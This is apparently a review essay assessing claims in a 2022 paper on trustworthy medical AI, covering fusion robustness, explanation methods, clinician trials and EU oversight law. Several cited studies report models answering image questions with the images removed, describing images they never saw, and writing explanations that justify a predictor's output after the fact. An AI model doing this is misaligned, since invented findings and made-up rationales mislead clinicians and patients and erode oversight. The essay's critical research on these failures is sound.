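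Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *MuteBench*, using six fusion models on nine sets of physiological recordings. They removed either whole channels, as when a sensor falls off, or stretches of time within each channel. Losing whole channels did more harm than losing stretches of time on seven of the nine datasets. With half the channels of a heart recording missing, two models lost only 0.014 and 0.017 in AUC, but another lost 0.075 on a different set of heart recordings. These tests were also fairly easy, because the models had trained on data with the same proportion missing and the channels of a heart recording share much more information than a photograph and a gene test do.

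Zheng and colleagues also used a generative model to fill in missing data in one of these datasets. This improved predictions when stretches of a recording were missing, but made them worse in the harder case, when whole channels were missing. Holzinger and colleagues recommend reconstructing missing readings as one use of fusion.

A model can also seem robust to a missing source because it never used that source. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a model that uses structured records, radiology text and heart measurements to predict death in intensive care. Hiding both the text and the heart measurements changed its AUC by 0.0004. The model relied almost entirely on the structured records, so the other two sources added no accuracy and provided no backup.

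The same problem affects general-purpose models that answer questions about medical images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models diagnostic questions with and without the images. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's score from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. The researchers then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% of these right without the images, where guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o got 3.4%, mostly because it declined to answer, which is the safer response.

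In another test, Gu and colleagues swapped the image in each of 40 questions for one that made a different answer correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Some of the new images may have been harder to read, but a model that properly combined image and text should have changed its answer more often.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models of 2025 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed without warning. The models often described the missing images in detail. Gemini 3 Pro frequently diagnosed melanoma when asked about a missing skin photograph. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On unseen questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Newer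 models may behave better, but a high score on these benchmarks still does not show that a model used the images.

### Does fusion improve explanations?

This is the hardest claim to test, and few researchers have tried. Only 32 of the 86 intensive-care studies used any explanation method. The most relevant attempt is xHAIM, which Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability*, a paper that cites the 2022 one. xHAIM extends HAIM, an earlier system that combined notes, images, tables and measurements over time.

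xHAIM first searches a patient's record for passages relevant to the question, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. A language model summarises them, and a second model converts the summaries into numbers. A predictor combines these numbers with the tables and measurements. Finally, a language model writes an explanation from the summaries, the prediction and medical reference knowledge, and cites the patient's documents.

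Petridis and colleagues tested the system on intensive-care data from 6,485 patients, using five random splits into training and test sets, with no patient in both sets of a split. The table gives the AUC in percent for the version built on the Llama language model. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers also trained the model that converts the summaries into numbers.

| Task | HAIM | xHAIM, not fine-tuned | xHAIM, fine-tuned |
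|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 84.8 | 90.6 | 98.3 |
| Enlarged heart | 81.1 | 85.9 | 97.4 |
| Pneumonia | 76.3 | 84.7 | 95.7 |
| Death within 48 hours | 82.0 | 82.7 | 83.3 |
| Length of stay | 75.5 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
| Average | 79.9 | 83.7 | 90.3 |

The baseline was already multimodal, so the large rise from 79.9 to 90.3 does not measure the value of fusion. Fine-tuning, which HAIM did not have, added 6.6 of the 10.4 points. The gains are also concentrated in the three conditions that radiologists name in their reports, which xHAIM reads. In a sample explanation, the strongest evidence for fluid around the lungs is a report stating that the fluid is present. The gains were small for death and length of stay, where no document contains the answer.

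Two of the study's authors, from an operations research centre, scored 50 explanations for each of two tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average scores for accurate citations were 4.26 and 4.00 on the task about fluid around the lungs, and 3.74 and 3.68 on the task about death within 48 hours. ChatGPT scored 1,000 explanations and gave similar averages. These scores are decent, and a doctor can check a cited report much faster than a coloured patch on an X-ray.

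But the scores show only that the explanations match the patient's record, not that they describe how the predictor reached its result. The language model writes its explanation after the prediction and has to justify whatever result it receives. In the sample explanation for a low risk of death, it writes that the predictor "likely weighed" the patient's improving lungs more heavily than other findings, which is a guess. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that the system needs testing outside this one database. They did not compare explanations from several modalities with explanations from one, so their study does not test the claim that fusion improves explanations.

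## The domain expert's role and the paper's reception

Robust training, fusion and explanation all leave some errors, and Holzinger and colleagues assign the medical expert to catch them. In the skin clinic, a dermatologist would supply knowledge that the photographs lack, such as which features of a mole matter. She would also check the model's results on demand, judge whether the model is robust enough to use, and remain responsible for the decision.

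Holzinger and his co-authors justify this trust in one sentence, without citing an experiment. They write that humans, "even if we make mistakes, can be considered a robust proxy" in decisions if they have good summaries of how robust the model is. The phrase comes from Holzinger's 2021 paper, where the expert has the narrower task of helping to choose which changes to an image a model should withstand. That is reasonable, since a dermatologist knows that slight blur does not change a diagnosis but a change of colour may. Judging a whole model is much harder. Holzinger is also more cautious in the 2021 abstract, where he writes that experts can help "sometimes, of course not always".

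### Measuring whether an explanation works

An expert can use an explanation to check a result only if she understands it. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) introduced causability to measure this in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*. By their definition, an explanation scores well if it brings an expert to a chosen level of causal understanding and she finds it effective, efficient and satisfying in the setting where she uses it. They modelled the word on "usability". Unlike explainability, which is a property of a system, causability depends on the person, so the same saliency map may score well with a dermatologist and badly with a patient.

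The definition is hard to apply because, as the 2019 paper acknowledges, measuring causal understanding of a machine's output requires a causal model to compare it with, and most machine-learning systems don't have one. In 2020, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller offered a practical substitute, a questionnaire called the System Causability Scale. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), for example that the explanation helped them understand causes, or that they needed no support to follow it. The score is the total divided by 50. If a dermatologist gives eight statements a 4 and two a 3, the score is 38/50, or 0.76.

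The questionnaire is quick, but it measures only whether users think they have understood. Suppose the map highlights a mole's border while the model relies on the ruler. The dermatologist may find this map clear and convincing and give it a high score. In a stricter test, she would have to predict the model's answer with the ruler removed.

Studies of clinicians show why the difference matters. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, reviewed 22 studies and found that health professionals mostly want explanations of individual results and often name heat maps as a reason for trust. But the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that such maps do well in questionnaires and much less well in the most rigorous experiments. In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate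 alone, 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate when they also had a saliency map. When the explanation led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

### The pneumonia case

Holzinger and colleagues take their main example of an error that a doctor would catch from a 2015 paper by Caruana and others. Holzinger's group describes the model in that paper as predicting a person's risk of pneumonia, but it predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia.

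In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on the records of pneumonia patients, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model learned readable rules from the same records, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

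The researchers could not tell what else the neural network had learned, so they chose a simpler and less accurate model. Caruana and his co-authors later returned to the problem with models that add up separate, visible contributions from each patient characteristic and from some pairs of characteristics. An expert can inspect the contribution from asthma and correct it. According to the 2019 causability paper, these models were about as accurate as the best unreadable ones.

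Holzinger and colleagues conclude that physicians can easily verify such results from experience. The case supports a narrower conclusion, because the doctors recognised the error in a general rule about asthma that a readable model had shown them. A doctor who saw only "low risk" for one patient might have attributed it to the patient's age or mild symptoms. The case is a good argument for models that are readable by design, but it provides little evidence about saliency maps.

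The asthma case is also a better argument for explanation than anything in the skin clinic, because validation at another hospital could have missed the error. If that hospital also sent asthma patients to intensive care, few of them would have died there either, and the model would have passed the test. The records show what happens to asthma patients under the usual treatment, but the decision to send someone home depends on what happens without that treatment.

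### Getting the expert's knowledge into the model

Once an expert has found such an error, correcting it in Caruana's models means editing one term. A deep neural network doesn't store what it has learned about asthma in a single place, and Holzinger and colleagues call integrating expert knowledge into the learning process a "core open problem".

Holzinger and colleagues mention a partial answer called mutual explanation, in which the system explains a result in words and the expert can correct the explanation as well as the result. The correction limits which rules the system may learn in future. This suits programs that learn explicit logical rules, but the network that analyzes the photographs of moles does not learn them.

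Holzinger's 2021 paper outlines another approach, for models that work on graphs of medical data. An algorithm replaces one patient's feature values with those of similar patients who received a different result, until this patient's result changes too. Each series of replacements answers a "what if" question. The expert studies many of these series together, then adds, deletes or reweights links in the graph. Holzinger does not test the procedure. It would also require the expert to know which links are real, and for most of the protein interactions in the 2022 paper, even the direction is unknown.

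### Can doctors tell good advice from bad?

Researchers have tested the expert's role as a checker by giving clinicians AI advice that is sometimes wrong. In one trial, Jabbour and colleagues recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The Hospitalist reports that 226 received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. They assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

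Wrong AI suggestions can mislead specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate, so the figures don't apply directly to hospitals. Still, very experienced readers got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong, which is when the expert is supposed to help.

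Training in AI does not stop doctors from being misled by flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received sound advice and the other advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and that flawed advice lowered scores by 14 percentage points. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial does not show how doctors with flawed advice compare with doctors who have no AI advice.

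The evidence on whether explanations help clinicians is mixed. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which saliency maps made radiologists working with AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, AI predictions reduced clinicians' errors in estimating the age of a pregnancy, but explanations did not significantly change how much they relied on the model. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians a model's reasoning did not undo the effect of its biased answers, although the estimates are very imprecise.

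The most detailed recent trial is by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group had no AI, while the other groups saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the control group. The gains from the other two formats, 5.0 and 2.5 points, were not statistically significant.

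The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice suggest otherwise. (The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.)

| Format of the advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
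| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong advice about as often when it came with step-by-step reasoning as when it came with almost no explanation. They followed correct advice more often with the reasoning, but GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases against 75%. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

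These trials test whether experts can check individual results, and often they can't. The "robust proxy" claim is about people who also know how robust the model is, which the trials don't test. A dermatologist who has learned that a model misses many melanomas on dark skin can ignore its results for those patients without having to spot each error. This seems a more promising job for an expert than checking every result.

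### Do specialists still outperform AI?

Checking also assumes that the expert knows better than the model, at least where the model is wrong. Holzinger and colleagues wrote that AI "cannot yet beat human specialists" and that specialists and AI perform best when they work together.

In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 on its own outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who had its advice. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Out of 100 cases, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning gets 80 right, and the radiologists overrule it in about 6 of those. It gets 20 wrong, and they overrule it in about 14. To match GPT-4, they would need the correct diagnosis in 6 of those 14 cases. They evidently found it in fewer, so their corrections didn't make up for the correct advice they rejected.

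An earlier trial had a similar result with generalists. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine had a median score of 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that advanced models now match or exceed trained physicians on kidney specialists' board examinations, though these are multiple-choice tests.

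The 2022 statement is therefore out of date for written cases with selected images, and GPT-4 is already an old model. But Spitzer's radiologists had only about 55 words of text per patient, whereas in a hospital they could look at earlier scans or phone the referring doctor. High scores on image questions can also be misleading, since the text-only model outscored radiologists without seeing any X-rays. In some experiments a doctor and a model together have outperformed either alone, as hoped, but a hospital can't assume that they will.

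### Verification, deployment and the law

Holzinger and colleagues were already wrong when they predicted that nobody would deploy medical AI without verification by an expert. Some of the verification they demand is easy to do without any explanation from the model. For example, a dermatologist can check a melanoma diagnosis with a biopsy. Verifying the model's causal reasoning is much harder, and hospitals use many devices whose reasoning nobody can verify in this way.

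Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, write that most commercial AI devices for radiology appear to count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly, and to ensure suitable accuracy and robustness, including protection against adversarial examples. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. According to VDE, a German engineering association, hospitals' own duties include suspending a system when risks or malfunctions arise.

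This shares the paper's concern for robustness and human control, but it does not require a doctor to retrace how the model reached each result. Goisauf and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 14 experts, think explanation is essential when developing a device but not necessarily in its daily use, where it helps mainly when a doctor disagrees with the result. They warn that having to verify every recommendation would seriously hinder adoption.

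The legal pressure has also been delayed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that an amendment postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. It is also not settled that human oversight works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes substantial criticism of the idea and argues that the Act's account of effective oversight is less useful in practice than it could be.

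### Citations and Holzinger's later work

By June 2026, Tampere University's page for Holzinger and colleagues' article showed 199 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. Citations are evidence that researchers know the paper, but not that they have adopted its methods. The xHAIM study, for instance, cites it, but the study's system is based on the earlier HAIM. In an article on "controllable AI", Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger cite it only as an overview of definitions of trustworthy AI.

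Holzinger has also applied the argument outside medicine. *Digital Transformation in Smart Farm and Forest Operations Needs Human-Centered AI* also names robustness and explainability as the two main components of trustworthy AI and recommends fusing several kinds of data, such as sensor readings and images. The human in the loop is a farmer or forester instead of a doctor. The paper says this expert can "often" help, a slightly less cautious claim than the "sometimes" of 2021.

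Controllable AI is a bigger change. Kieseberg and colleagues argue that current definitions of trustworthy AI demand so much explanation that many complex systems, such as cancer detection with a doctor in the loop, would find them difficult or impossible to meet. They point out that people often can't explain their own decisions either, and that society manages by watching for bad decisions and correcting them. They therefore ask only for controls that detect when a system strays too far from its expected behaviour, and for ways to recalibrate it or shut it down. They state that this definition does not require explainability.

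This contradicts the 2022 paper, which called explainable models an "absolute necessity" in medicine. But explanation still has a supporting role. One suggested control compares a complex model's answers with those of a simpler, explainable one, and another checks them against fixed rules. The expert is also still needed to define the expected behaviour. The pneumonia model's predictions agreed with the hospitals' records, so a control based on those records would have found nothing wrong. A rule that asthma must never lower a patient's estimated risk would have caught the error, but only if a doctor had thought of it beforehand.

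Holzinger has not settled on this position. In the editorial *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?* (2025), he and two colleagues concede that complete oversight may no longer be viable in some contexts, but they still count explainable AI and human-in-the-loop systems among the ways to preserve some of it. *Research Frontiers in Machine Learning & Knowledge Extraction* (2025), a research agenda he co-wrote, lists explainable AI as one of ten priorities and human oversight as part of another.
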